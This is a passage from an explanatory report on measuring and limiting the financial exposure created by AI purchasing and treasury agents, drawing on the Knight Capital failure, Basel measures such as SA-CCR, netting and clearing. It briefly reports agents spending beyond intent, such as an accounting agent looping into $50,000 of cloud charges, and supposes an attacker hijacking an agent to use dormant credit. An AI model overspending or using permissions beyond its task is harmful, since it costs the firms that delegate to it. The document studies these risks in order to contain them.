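The router broke each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code on it in late July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code also reused the setting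 that had switched on the old function.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with that setting on. The server sent out small orders continuously, regardless of how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, or nearly 90,000 a minute, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The average trade was about 100 shares, which would not have looked unusual by itself, but together the trades left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Knight lost more than $460 million.

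From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open, so staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the router stayed connected. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, which the SEC concluded it needed.

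The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. Staff watched positions on a separate screen that did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a limit that blocked orders could have stopped the trading almost at once. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

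The case supports the argument, recalled in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, that risk monitoring should work on the same time scale as the trading system. It also shows that monitoring is not enough if nothing happens when it detects a problem.

### Losses outside the formula

The formula can understate exposure if the manager counts only the agent's current balance. Suppose the distributor gave an agent a separate account holding $10,000, but set the account to refill from the shared $2 million whenever the balance fell below $2,000. The agent could then spend the money in both accounts. An overdraft also increases what an agent can spend, as does income that arrives while it is running. Lobstar Wilde's wallet collected fees whenever people traded the token named after it. Three days after its owner put in $50,000, the wallet held more than $300,000, despite the mistaken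 transfer. F should therefore include every automatic transfer and likely receipt during the time to stop, unless the agent can spend only from a fixed balance.

Fees and penalties come on top of the transactions. A supplier may charge for cancelling an order, and a bank may charge for an overdraft. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in addition to its trading loss (SEC, 2013). Where a contract fixes the fee, the manager can add the maximum to the agent's ceiling, but a regulator's penalty is harder to bound in advance.

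Consequential damage is the further harm a bad transaction causes, and it can be larger than the transaction itself. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in cloud charges also disrupted ongoing business transactions. If the distributor's agents emptied the shared account the day before payroll, the firm might have to borrow at short notice or pay its staff late. A manager can describe these losses and sometimes limit them, for example by paying wages from an account that no agent can reach. But the manager can't calculate how large they could be from the size of the transactions, so they belong in a separate entry beside the $40,000.

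### From gross commitment to final loss

The gross commitment is usually larger than the firm's loss after recoveries. Suppose one of the distributor's agents commits its full $40,000 to unwanted packaging. The firm has paid $25,000 and owes another $15,000.

One supplier takes back $10,000 worth of the paid goods and keeps a 15% restocking fee, so the firm recovers $8,500. The firm resells the other $15,000 worth for $9,000. It cancels $12,000 of the unpaid orders without charge, but must accept and pay for the remaining $3,000 worth, which it resells for $1,000. The final loss is $9,500, with $7,500 from the goods it had already paid for and $2,000 from the orders it had not.

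The firm could not have relied on that figure beforehand, because each recovery depended on someone else's decision. A supplier that refused returns would have raised the loss, and a payment to a fraudster may leave nothing to return or resell. Consumers face the same uncertainty. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, advises them to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing and revoke the agent's access.

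Recovery also takes time. The distributor needs $25,000 in cash on the day of the error, but the refund and the resale money may arrive weeks later. A firm that measures only its final losses could run short of cash even if it eventually recovers most of what its agents spent.

The gap can be much wider for market positions. Knight's unwanted long and short positions totaled about $6.65 billion, and it lost around 7% of that. Knight could not have known the percentage while the router was running, partly because its own trading moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

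## Expressing exposure on a standard scale

One of the distributor's purchasing agents can commit at most $40,000 in a day. The distributor's treasury agent might hold $16 million of currency forwards without having paid anything. The forwards' face value is 400 times the purchasing agent's daily limit, but this ratio overstates their relative risk because the firm receives one currency in exchange for the other. To decide which agent needs tighter limits, the distributor has to measure both agents' exposure on the same scale.

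Banks have the same problem with loans, unused credit lines and derivatives. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets international banking standards, which national regulators write into their own rules. Three Basel measures are useful for agents: a factor that converts unused credit into exposure, a limit on exposure to any one counterparty, and a formula for derivatives. The distributor can borrow these methods, although it is not a bank and need not follow the standards.

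### Four choices behind an exposure figure

Two firms with identical agents can report very different exposures if they use different units or time periods, or different rules for counting unused authority or offsetting positions.

Exposures need more than a shared currency to be comparable, because commitments with the same face value can lead to very different losses. If the distributor orders $10 million of useless packaging, it could lose nearly all of that money. If it agrees to buy $10 million worth of euros and the euro falls by 5%, it loses about $500,000. Adding the two face values would give $20 million, which is a poor measure of what the firm could lose.

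The period matters because limits reset. An agent that can pay $25,000 a day can pay $175,000 over seven days, which is more than an agent limited to $100,000 a week. For payments and orders, the right period is the time it takes to stop the agent. For a forward, it is the time until the firm has closed the position.

A report that counts only existing orders leaves out unused authority. Suppose two agents may each have up to $15,000 in unpaid orders, and one has $12,000 outstanding while the other has none. The report would show no exposure for the second agent, although both could owe $15,000 within minutes.

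Offsets can change a figure just as much. A treasury agent that has agreed to buy $10 million worth of euros and sell $6 million worth has forwards with a total face value of $16 million, but a net position of only $4 million. The firm's gain or loss when the euro moves depends on the net figure. If the contracts are with different dealers, the net figure is a poor guide to what the firm could lose if one dealer failed, because the firm would still owe the other in full.

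### Converting unused authority into exposure

A company with a $10 million credit line may have borrowed only $4 million, but it could draw the rest before it defaults. A bank therefore multiplies the undrawn $6 million by a credit conversion factor and adds the result to the amount already lent. Basel's factor for most commitments is 40%, which gives an exposure of $6.4 million. The factor is 10% for commitments the bank can cancel at any time without notice, which would give an exposure of $4.6 million.

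The same arithmetic works for an agent. Suppose a purchasing agent may leave $15,000 of orders unpaid and has $5,000 outstanding. With a 40% factor, its exposure is $5,000 plus 40% of the unused $10,000, or $9,000. But the agent could order another $10,000 of goods in the next minute, and the firm would then owe $15,000. The $9,000 is only an estimate of how much of its authority the agent will use, and any factor below 100% can understate the exposure in this way. Counting the unused amount in full gives a hard ceiling, provided the ordering system enforces the $15,000 limit.

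The gap grows with the number of agents. If all 20 purchasing agents have $5,000 outstanding, the 40% factor gives a total of $180,000, but the ceiling is $300,000. A bank with thousands of borrowers can expect heavy use of some credit lines to coincide with light use of others. But the distributor's agents all run on one model, so a single fault could make them all use their full limits on the same day.

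An agent that fails over a weekend could exhaust its authority before anyone knows to withdraw it, so a firm's ability to withdraw that authority at any time is a weak reason to apply the 10% factor. Regulators also chose the Basel factors for bank customers, whose borrowing may have little in common with an agent's faults. A firm could calculate its own factor from its agents' records and use it to forecast how much cash they will need, but it should not use that factor to set a loss limit.

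### Limiting exposure to one counterparty

Basel's large exposures limit caps how much a bank can have at risk with one counterparty or a group of connected counterparties. The general limit is 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which consists mostly of shareholders' money. A bank with $1 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore have up to $250 million at risk with a borrower and its subsidiaries combined. The limit is meant to let the bank survive the failure of any one counterparty or connected group.

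The distributor's existing limits apply to each agent separately, so they don't prevent this kind of concentration. All 20 purchasing agents could pay the same supplier $25,000 in advance on the same day. No agent would have broken its daily limit, but the firm would have $500,000 at risk if the supplier went bankrupt before shipping. If the distributor applied the 25% rule to, say, $3 million of its own capital, it could have at most $750,000 at risk with that supplier. Its agents could reach this cap on the second day. To enforce it, the payment system would have to add up all agents' payments to a supplier before releasing each new payment.

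This would limit counterparty exposure but do much less about authority exposure. The agents could still spread their payments across 50 suppliers and fill the warehouse with goods nobody needs, without coming near the cap for any supplier.

### How banks measure exposure on derivatives

An unpaid order has a fixed price, but a forward's value changes every day. Banks that lack approval to use their own models for this risk use the standardised approach to counterparty credit risk, or SA-CCR. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* defines exposure as:

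**Exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + multiplier × add-on)**

A bank applies the formula separately to each netting set. *APS 180 Capital Adequacy* (2023), the Australian regulator APRA's version of the standard, defines a netting set as a group of transactions with a single counterparty under an eligible netting agreement. A contract outside such an agreement forms its own netting set.

**Replacement cost** is what the firm would lose if the dealer failed today and the firm had to replace its contracts at current prices. For contracts without regular collateral payments, the formula is:

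**Replacement cost = max(V − C, 0)**

V is the contracts' combined current value to the firm, and C is the value of any collateral the firm holds, minus a deduction for possible price falls. If the firm owes the dealer money overall, the replacement cost is zero.

**The add-on** allows for the contracts becoming more valuable before the dealer fails, which would increase the firm's loss. For contracts without regular collateral payments, it covers a period of up to one year. To calculate it for currency contracts, the firm converts the foreign currency amount of each contract into its own currency and multiplies it by a maturity factor. This factor is 1 for a contract with at least a year left. For a shorter contract, it is the square root of the remaining fraction of a year, so it is 0.5 for a contract with three months left. Purchases of the foreign currency count as positive and sales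 as negative. The firm then adds up all contracts in the same currency pair, ignores the sign of the total, and takes 4% of it.

The percentage depends on how much prices in each market tend to move. It is 18% for oil and gas, 32% for the shares of a single company, and 40% for electricity. Assuming the contracts last at least a year, a $4 million net position therefore has an add-on of $160,000 if it is in one currency pair and $1.6 million if it is in electricity. These percentages put contracts with equal face values but different risks on the same scale.

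**The multiplier** reduces the add-on if the contracts have a negative value or the firm holds more collateral than they are worth. In both cases the contracts must gain some value before the dealer's failure would cost the firm anything. The CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, writes out the formula in its rulebook. With the floor of 5% filled in, it is:

**Multiplier = min{1, 0.05 + 0.95 × exp[(V − C) / (2 × 0.95 × add-on)]}**

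Here exp is the exponential function. The multiplier is 1 whenever V exceeds C, and it never falls below 0.05, so an open net position always produces some exposure.

The factor of 1.4 came from the method for banks that use their own models, according to the Basel Committee's original SA-CCR standard. It allows for risks that a calculation for one dealer cannot capture, such as several dealers failing together or a dealer becoming more likely to fail just as it owes the most. Under the Committee's *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk*, supervisors may require a higher factor from a bank with few counterparties. The distributor has only three dealers, so 1.4 may be too low for it.

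### The treasury agent's two forwards

Suppose the treasury agent has made two one-year forwards with the same dealer. One is to buy $10 million worth of euros and is now worth $200,000 to the firm. The other is to sell $6 million worth of euros and is now worth −$150,000 to the firm. An enforceable netting agreement covers both, and neither side has pledged collateral.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Result |
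|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $200,000 − $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Add-on | 4% × ($10 million − $6 million) | $160,000 |
| Multiplier | The formula gives about 1.17, so the maximum applies | 1 |
| Exposure | 1.4 × ($50,000 + $160,000) | $294,000 |

The Basel Committee's rulebook still contained all of these factors in August 2026, in a version that took effect in January 2023. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority uses the same formula in its rules for 2027, but replaces the factor of 1.4 with 1 when the counterparty is a non-financial company or a pension scheme. A UK dealer would therefore use 1 to measure its exposure to the distributor, while the distributor would use 1.4 to measure its exposure to the dealer.

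Small changes to the contracts can have a large effect on the result:

| Change | Replacement cost | Multiplier × add-on | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $160,000 | $294,000 |
| The sale falls due in three months | $50,000 | $280,000 | $462,000 |
| The sale is of yen instead of euros | $50,000 | $640,000 | $966,000 |
| The agent buys another $10 million worth of euros for delivery in a year | $50,000 | $560,000 | $854,000 |
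| The euro falls by 5% | $0 | about $94,000 | about $131,000 |

(The second and third changes assume that the contracts' current values stay the same.)

If the sale is due in three months, it offsets the purchase for only part of the year, so its maturity factor drops to 0.5. If the sale is in yen, it cannot offset the euro purchase in the add-on, because SA-CCR allows offsets there only within a currency pair. The current values still net against each other, so the replacement cost does not change. Without the netting agreement, exposure would be higher still, because the contract that favours the dealer would no longer reduce the firm's claim.

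### What the $294,000 leaves out

SA-CCR measures what the firm could lose if the dealer failed, not the cost of a bad trade when the dealer is sound. When the euro falls by 5%, the firm's contracts lose about $200,000 in value, yet its SA-CCR exposure drops from $294,000 to about $131,000. A manager who watched only the SA-CCR figure would think the agent had become safer.

The figure also covers only trades the agent has already made. One more purchase of $10 million worth of euros would raise exposure to $854,000, and SA-CCR would not prevent it. The PRA's rules cover a related gap called rollover risk, where a bank understates its exposure by leaving out future trades it expects to make with a counterparty. A bank can ask its traders what they plan to do, but a faulty agent's past trading may not predict its future trades, so the firm needs a limit on new positions that the trading system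 enforces.

The firm could lose more than $294,000 even on existing trades. If the euro rose by 10%, the contracts would gain about $400,000, bringing their value to $450,000, and the firm could lose all of it if the dealer then failed. The 4% factor allows for ordinary movement over the year, but exchange rates sometimes move further.

The purchasing agent's $40,000 is not directly comparable to the $294,000, because the first is a ceiling on what one agent can commit in a day and the second is an estimate of what a dealer's failure could cost over a year. To compare the agents, the distributor needs both kinds of figure for each.

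### Blast radius as a measure of exposure

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes a closer translation of bank measures. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the exposure they would lose, and the exposure at default, which is the amount owed when the borrower defaults. The paper gives each factor a counterpart for agents. For exposure at default, this is the agent's "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach.

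They also adapt the conversion factor for unused credit into a "capability conversion factor", which converts permissions that an agent has but does not normally use into the exposure they could create. Nagaraj and Lee warn that this factor is highest under stress, for example when an attacker has taken control of the agent and is seeking more access. Suppose a purchasing agent can order on credit through a supplier's website but has always used the distributor's own system. A conversion factor based on its history would be near zero, yet a hijacked agent could use the supplier's entire credit line. This is a good reason to count dormant permissions in full when calculating a ceiling.

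Blast radius helps show what an agent can reach, but it needs two changes to measure financial exposure. It describes the reach of one action, but the accounting agent stuck in a loop did its damage through thousands of small ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, extra steps increase the probability of at least one harmful action but not the blast radius. A firm would have to count everything the agent could do before someone stopped it, which is what authority exposure measures. It would also have to keep money separate from other units, because it cannot add 500 leaked customer records to $40,000.

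Nagaraj and Lee argue that not every bank measure carries over to agents, which have no equivalent of capital, the money a bank holds to absorb losses. Their reasons are that harms from agents come in units that can't be converted into one another, that safeguards against one kind of harm may not protect against another, and that some harm is irreversible. The last point is convincing for leaked data, which no reserve can retrieve, but less so for one of their own examples, an irrevocable payment. If an agent sends $25,000 to a fraudster, the firm may never get the money back, but a reserve of $25,000 would still let it pay its bills. The difficulty is knowing how large the reserve should be, which requires a reliable ceiling on the loss.

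The paper does not provide a scale that firms could use today. All of its numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating blast radius from real deployments is an unsolved problem.

### The state of official standards

As of October 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to have adopted a measure of the financial exposure an agent creates. Existing bank rules cover part of this exposure. SA-CCR applies to a bank's derivatives whether a person or an agent made the trade, so the bank's figures include an agent's open positions but not its authority to open more.

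Official work on agents has concentrated on controls. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* lists the controls proposed for agents, including approval checkpoints, dual authorisation for financial transactions and kill switches. Certavixx supports these controls but objects that the practices apply to "AI use cases", a term that firms will interpret differently. Two firms could follow all 12 practices and still define what they are governing differently. Certavixx also points out that US guidance on model risk, revised in 2026, excludes agentic AI.

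The company proposes that firms assess the whole system they delegate authority to, including the AI model, its tools and its permissions. They would classify each system by its materiality, autonomy, reversibility and connectivity, and by how fast problems spread. Agreeing on what counts as part of the system would also help firms measure exposure, since a firm that leaves out an agent's supplier accounts will underreport its exposure. But unless someone defines materiality in money, the classification will not show whether an agent can lose $40,000 or $4 million.

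### What a comparable report would contain

The fields below combine the bank measures with the method for calculating authority exposure. No standards body has endorsed them. The example assumes that the purchasing agent has paid $10,000 and placed $6,000 of unpaid orders so far today. The treasury agent holds only the two euro forwards.

| Field | One purchasing agent | Treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
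| What it can reach | Shared account and ordering accounts at 50 suppliers | Trading lines with three dealers |
| Currency and time of measurement | US dollars, noon today | US dollars, noon today |
| Time to stop | Before midnight | Before midnight, but positions stay open |
| Already committed | $10,000 paid and $6,000 of unpaid orders | Forwards to buy $10 million and sell $6 million worth of euros |
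| Unused authority, counted in full | $15,000 of payments and $9,000 of orders | No limit on new positions |
| Amounts before and after offsets | $40,000 in both cases | $16 million before, $4 million after |
| Current value of open contracts | Not applicable | $50,000 |
| Loss if a counterparty fails | Up to $10,000, if none of the paid goods have arrived | $294,000 under SA-CCR, over one year |
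| Most it can commit before it is stopped | $40,000 | No ceiling |
| What enforces the ceiling | Payment and ordering systems | Nothing |

Unused authority appears in full so that readers can apply whatever conversion factor they think is realistic. If the report gave only a converted total, they could not recover the original amount without knowing the factor. The amounts before offsets are also useful, because a reader who doubts that the netting agreement would hold in court can start from the larger figure.

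The loss from a counterparty's failure has its own row because the $10,000 the purchasing agent has already paid is also part of that agent's $40,000.

The last two rows show that the distributor should deal with the treasury agent first. That agent has no enforced limit on new positions, so its $294,000 exposure, which may look manageable to a firm with $2 million in its account, could be many times larger by the end of the day. The purchasing agent's entry should also read "no ceiling" if any supplier's website still accepts orders that the ordering system does not check.

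A report like this can become outdated overnight, so Certavixx recommends that firms reassess a system when something about it changes, such as its model, tools or permissions, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. The distributor would have reason to update its report if an agent got a login to a new supplier's website, because the login could give the agent a new line of credit.

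## Netting obligations across counterparties

The treasury agent's exposure is $294,000 if an enforceable agreement lets the firm offset its two forwards, worth $200,000 and −$150,000, against each other when the dealer fails. Without such an agreement, the exposure is about $1.09 million.

Two companies can net the payments they owe each other on a given day, or net all their contracts when one of them defaults. Three or more companies can net debts that run in a circle. Each method reduces a different part of counterparty exposure and has its own legal conditions.

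### Payment netting

Payment netting combines the amounts two parties owe each other in the same currency on the same day, so only the difference changes hands. Suppose both of the treasury agent's forwards fall due on the same date. Without netting, the firm sends the dealer about $10 million for the euros it is buying and the $6 million worth of euros it is selling. If the dealer fails after receiving both payments but before sending anything back, the firm could lose all $16 million. With netting, the firm sends about $4 million and waits for $4 million worth of euros.

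The parties only have to agree to this in their contract. But if the agreement covers only payments, the two forwards remain separate contracts until they fall due, which doesn't help if the dealer fails a month earlier. Netting by novation goes further. As APRA defines it, the agreement automatically merges all obligations in the same currency for the same date into a single net obligation that legally replaces them.

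### Close-out netting

Close-out netting applies when one party defaults. The agreement ends all the contracts it covers, values them and combines the values into one sum. If the dealer failed today, the firm would claim $50,000. Without such an agreement, the dealer's liquidator could in some legal systems demand the full $150,000, while the firm waited with the other creditors for a share of the $200,000 it was owed.

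The Basel Committee lets a bank count close-out netting only if the contract creates a single legal obligation covering all the included transactions. The bank also needs written legal opinions concluding that courts would uphold the net amount. These must cover the law where the counterparty is chartered, the laws governing the trades and the netting agreement, and, if a trade went through a foreign branch, the law where that branch is located. The bank must keep the opinions under review. If any of the supervisors involved doubts that the agreement is enforceable under its own laws, neither party can count the netting.

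A court would ask the distributor the same questions, so the distributor should let the treasury agent trade only with dealer entities whose agreements a lawyer has checked. A trade with a dealer's foreign branch could fall outside the agreement even if the branch appears on the screen under the same name.

### The two forwards without a netting agreement

Without an agreement, the firm has to apply the SA-CCR formula to each forward separately and add the results.

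| | Purchase of $10 million worth of euros | Sale of $6 million worth of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| Replacement cost | $200,000 | $0 |
| Add-on (4%) | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.734 |
| Exposure | 1.4 × ($200,000 + $400,000) = $840,000 | 1.4 × (0.734 × $240,000) = about $247,000 |

The multiplier for the sale is below 1 because the contract has a negative value:

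**0.05 + 0.95 × exp[−150,000 / (2 × 0.95 × 240,000)] = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.720 = 0.734**

The sale adds $247,000 even though the firm currently owes money on it, because a fall in the euro could make it profitable. The total of $1.09 million is somewhat pessimistic for a single dealer. The purchase gains when the euro rises and the sale gains when it falls, so the firm could not lose both add-ons at once. SA-CCR allows for this offset only if the contracts share a netting agreement.

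The exposure is also $1.09 million if the agent makes the purchase with one dealer and the sale with another, even if the firm has a perfect netting agreement with each. An agent that always picks the dealer with the best price could therefore increase the firm's counterparty exposure without changing its net currency position. It may be better to accept a slightly worse price from the dealer that already holds the opposite contract.

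### Netting among three companies

Suppose the distributor (A) owes a packaging maker (B) $100, B owes a paper mill (C) $80, and C owes A $70. If each company pays its own debt, $250 changes hands. On balance, though, A owes $30, B is owed $20, and C is owed $10. A could settle all three debts by paying $20 to B and $10 to C, which reduces the total paid to $30.

How the companies arrived at the new debts doesn't matter if A pays immediately. But if the debts stay open for a month, C is exposed to A, a company it never chose to lend to, instead of B. *TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) points out that trade compression, which derivatives dealers use to cancel redundant contracts, can move risk in this way.

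A central counterparty, or CCP, is a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. With a CCP, A would owe the clearing house $30, and the clearing house would owe $20 to B and $10 to C. If A defaulted, the CCP would have to absorb the loss, using collateral and a fund its members pay into, and it might share a large loss among them. (Some writers on agents use "clearing" differently. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, mean deciding whether an agent met its obligation.)

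The three companies could also keep their original debtors by subtracting the smallest debt in the circle, $70, from each of the three debts. A would then owe B $30, and B would owe C $10.

| Arrangement | Debts that remain | Who could lose if A fails |
|---|---|---|
| No netting | A owes B $100, B owes C $80, C owes A $70 | B, up to $100 |
| Compression | A owes B $20 and C $10 | B, up to $20, and C, up to $10 |
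| Central counterparty | A owes the CCP $30, the CCP owes B $20 and C $10 | The CCP, up to $30 |
| Cancelling the circle | A owes B $30, B owes C $10 | B, up to $30 |

Cancelling the circle leaves $40 to pay instead of $30, but a single operation can remove the extra $10. *Cycles Protocol* (2025) describes a chain of debts in which the first company pays the last one directly, while set-off notices discharge every debt in between at the same time. Here A would pay $20 to B and $10 to C, and B's debt to C would be discharged without B handling that money. C does not have to rely on a promise from A, because it receives the cash when it gives up its claim on B.

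Companies already net trade debts on a large scale. Fleischman and Buchman (2026), in *Deepening the Secondary Market*, report that a national system in Slovenia has netted these debts for decades. Both work for the company behind the Cycles protocol, so they have an interest in the idea. Romania also has a national service that nets circles of debt, according to *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (2026).

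The legal basis is weaker than for netting between two parties. Every company whose debts change has to agree, either in advance through the rules of a scheme or case by case. Insolvency is a harder problem. If A goes bankrupt, the $70 that C owes it should normally go to all of A's creditors, but cancelling the circle in effect uses that money to pay B. Courts generally allow set-off in bankruptcy only between debts that the same two parties owe each other. If A fails after the companies agree to net but before they do so, the agreement may not hold. Until the netting takes effect, the distributor should measure its exposure from the original debts.

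### When a company fails to fund its share

Aronoff and colleagues designed TradeMech to net as much as possible while leaving each company exposed only to its original counterparties. The method first nets the trades between each pair of companies, then splits what remains into circles and chains. In a circle of money debts, nobody has to pay. In a chain, only the first company pays and only the last one receives. New contracts covering each circle or chain replace the original ones.

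In the three-company example, this gives a circle of $70, a chain of $20 from A to B, and a chain of $10 from A through B to C. A must lock $30 in escrow, where a third party holds the money until every payment in the group is ready.

If A fails to lock the $10 for C, TradeMech takes A's link out of that chain and turns it back into an ordinary $10 debt from A to B. It then nets what is left, which is only B's debt to C, so B must now lock $10. If B can't do so either, that debt also goes back to its original form. The process repeats until everyone in each remaining group has locked the required amount, and the money moves only after that. If A funds nothing, it ends up owing B $30, and C still depends on B for payment.

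This protects C from a debtor it did not choose, but B may suddenly need cash it expected A to supply. Aronoff and colleagues prove that the method preserves who bears the risk of a default. They do not claim that the amount at risk stays the same, and it can fall because netting removes money that would only have passed through companies in the middle. The method works only where companies trade one or two interchangeable things, such as money and a particular bond. It could net the distributor's invoices once everyone agreed on the amounts, but not a pallet of boxes against a software subscription.

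### When clearing raises total exposure

A central counterparty (CCP) can increase exposure if it clears only some of a firm's contracts. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) gives an example with two dealers. Dealer B owes dealer A $100 million on credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. A owes B $150 million on interest-rate swaps. If they net the two debts, B has $50 million at risk. If they move only the credit default swaps to a CCP, B's $100 million debt no longer reduces its claim on A, so B has $150 million at risk. A also has a $100 million claim on the CCP.

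The CCP allows netting across dealers within one class of contracts, but breaks up netting across classes with each dealer. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many dealers take part and how many classes there are. Duffie and Zhu model N firms that trade K equally risky classes, with contract values that are independent and normally distributed. Average expected exposure before collateral is proportional to:

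- (N − 1)√K without a CCP
- (N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1) with a CCP for one class

Clearing one class therefore reduces exposure only if K is less than N² / [4(N − 1)]. This requires at least seven firms when there are two classes and at least 15 when there are four.

If the distributor's treasury agent also began trading fuel contracts with the same three dealers, there would be four firms and two classes of contracts. The two expressions would then give 4.24 without clearing and 4.73 with only the forwards cleared, an increase in expected exposure of about 12%. If the agent traded only forwards, clearing all of them would lower expected exposure. The model is too simple to predict the distributor's actual figures because its forwards and fuel contracts would carry different risks. Still, the result is a good reason to calculate exposure with and without clearing before moving one class of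 contracts.

Using several clearing houses (CCPs) creates the same problem. Duffie and Zhu concluded in the 2011 published version that clearing different classes in separate CCPs always gives higher exposure than clearing them together in one. Fleischman and Buchman's *How Trade Credit Could Deepen Settlement Liquidity* (2026) argues for a layer that nets across CCPs, mainly because each CCP nets only within its own rule book. A New York Fed staff report, *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* (2015), found that a CCP is unlikely to help when a few key firms hold the network together, although it can make exposures less variable.

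In these results, a dollar owed by a CCP counts the same as a dollar owed by a dealer. A well-funded CCP may be much less likely to fail, which would favour clearing. But clearing also concentrates risk, and Duffie and Zhu list clearing houses that failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. The distributor would probably not face the CCP directly. According to Fleischman and Buchman, most companies other than banks reach a CCP through a clearing member, usually a bank or broker. The distributor would therefore need to know what happens to its contracts if that member fails.

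### What netting does for purchasing agents

A firm can use netting to recover a purchasing agent's mistaken payment only if it owes money to the recipient. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $25,000 for an invoice the firm has already settled. If the firm owes the same supplier $18,000 for other deliveries, it may be able to deduct the overpayment from that debt, leaving $7,000 to recover. If it owes the $18,000 to a different supplier, it still has to pay that supplier in full and recover the whole $25,000 separately. If the payment went to a fraudster, netting can't reduce the loss because the firm owes the fraudster nothing.

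Netting also doesn't limit the agent's next act, and it can increase the amount the agent may commit. Each agent may have up to $15,000 of new orders unpaid. If the ordering system deducts refunds before applying this limit, and a supplier owes the distributor a $10,000 refund, an agent could order $25,000 of goods from that supplier. If the supplier then rejected the refund claim, the distributor would owe the full $25,000. The distributor should apply the limit to the amount before offsets, which keeps the ceiling at $15,000 whatever happens to the refund.

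An agent uses delegated authority when it agrees to net obligations. By accepting a compression proposal, it could exchange a claim on a strong company for a claim on a weak one without spending anything. Existing payment controls may not catch this. *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (2026) notes that AP2, a protocol that ties an agent's payments to signed instructions from its principal, covers authorising payments but not discharging several claims at once. The paper proposes that agents may find and negotiate offsets, while software that follows fixed rules controls whether the firm commits to them. The distributor could use such a rule to reject any proposal that gives it a new debtor.

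### Errors in netted figures

An agent that matches debts by trading name may offset debts owed by one company against debts owed to another. Suppose a supplier group's packaging subsidiary owes a distributor $25,000, and the distributor owes the group's haulage subsidiary the same amount. If the packaging subsidiary fails, the distributor may still have to pay the haulage subsidiary in full. A manager therefore has to net each company's debts separately, even though checking concentration requires adding up exposures across the group.

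The manager should also leave a disputed claim out of the netted figure until the other party accepts it or a court upholds it. If the distributor claims $10,000 for damaged goods and the supplier denies the claim, an agent that deducts the money from its next payment may put the distributor in breach of contract. The supplier could then stop shipping.

A valid offset can be useless if the two payments fall due at different times. If the distributor must pay a supplier on Monday and the supplier's refund is due on Thursday, the distributor needs the full amount in cash on Monday and bears the risk that the supplier fails before paying the refund. Banks face a similar problem when protection ends before the exposure it covers. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* to credit risk mitigation allows them at most partial credit for such protection, and none once it has less than three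 months left.

The same rules forbid banks from counting the effect of any protection twice, which is easy to do by accident. The $294,000 for the treasury agent is already net of the $150,000 the firm owes the dealer, so a manager who subtracts that debt again would report $144,000. Having several agents can multiply the mistake. If a supplier issues a $10,000 credit note and each of the 20 purchasing agents deducts it from a different payment, the firm will have claimed $200,000 of offsets. The payment system can prevent this by marking the credit as used as soon as the first agent applies it.

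## Securing the remaining exposure with collateral, escrow and insurance

After netting, the distributor still has $294,000 of exposure to its dealer, and netting rarely reduces the $40,000 that one purchasing agent can commit. The distributor can reduce the remaining exposure by having someone set money aside in advance or promise to pay for losses.

| Device | Who puts up the money | When the money moves | Whose loss it limits |
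|---|---|---|---|
| Prefunded account | The principal | When the agent pays someone | The principal's, on payments from that account |
| Escrow | The buyer, who pays it to a third party | To the seller if it meets the agreed condition, otherwise back to the buyer | The buyer's if the seller fails to deliver, and the seller's if the buyer fails to pay |
| Collateral | The party that might fail | Back to that party if it performs, otherwise to the other side | The party holding the collateral |
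| Margin | The party whose contracts have lost value, and sometimes both parties at the start | Whenever prices move far enough | The party that would lose if the other failed |
| Insurance | The insurer, in return for a premium | After the insurer accepts a claim | The policyholder's, up to the policy limit |

### Prefunding an agent's account

Suppose the distributor gives one purchasing agent its own prefunded account holding $10,000, with no overdraft or automatic refill. The agent can then pay out at most $10,000, however long staff take to stop it. With only the daily limit, it could have paid out $75,000 over the 54-hour weekend.

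The agent can still leave $15,000 of new orders unpaid, however, so it can commit $25,000 in total.

The distributor could instead require the agent to pay for everything when it orders. Prefunding would reduce the distributor's authority exposure, because the agent could commit at most the $10,000 in the account if no supplier would ship to it on credit. But the distributor would then pay before delivery, which would increase its counterparty exposure, since it could lose the money if a supplier failed before shipping.

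### Collateral and margin from a dealer

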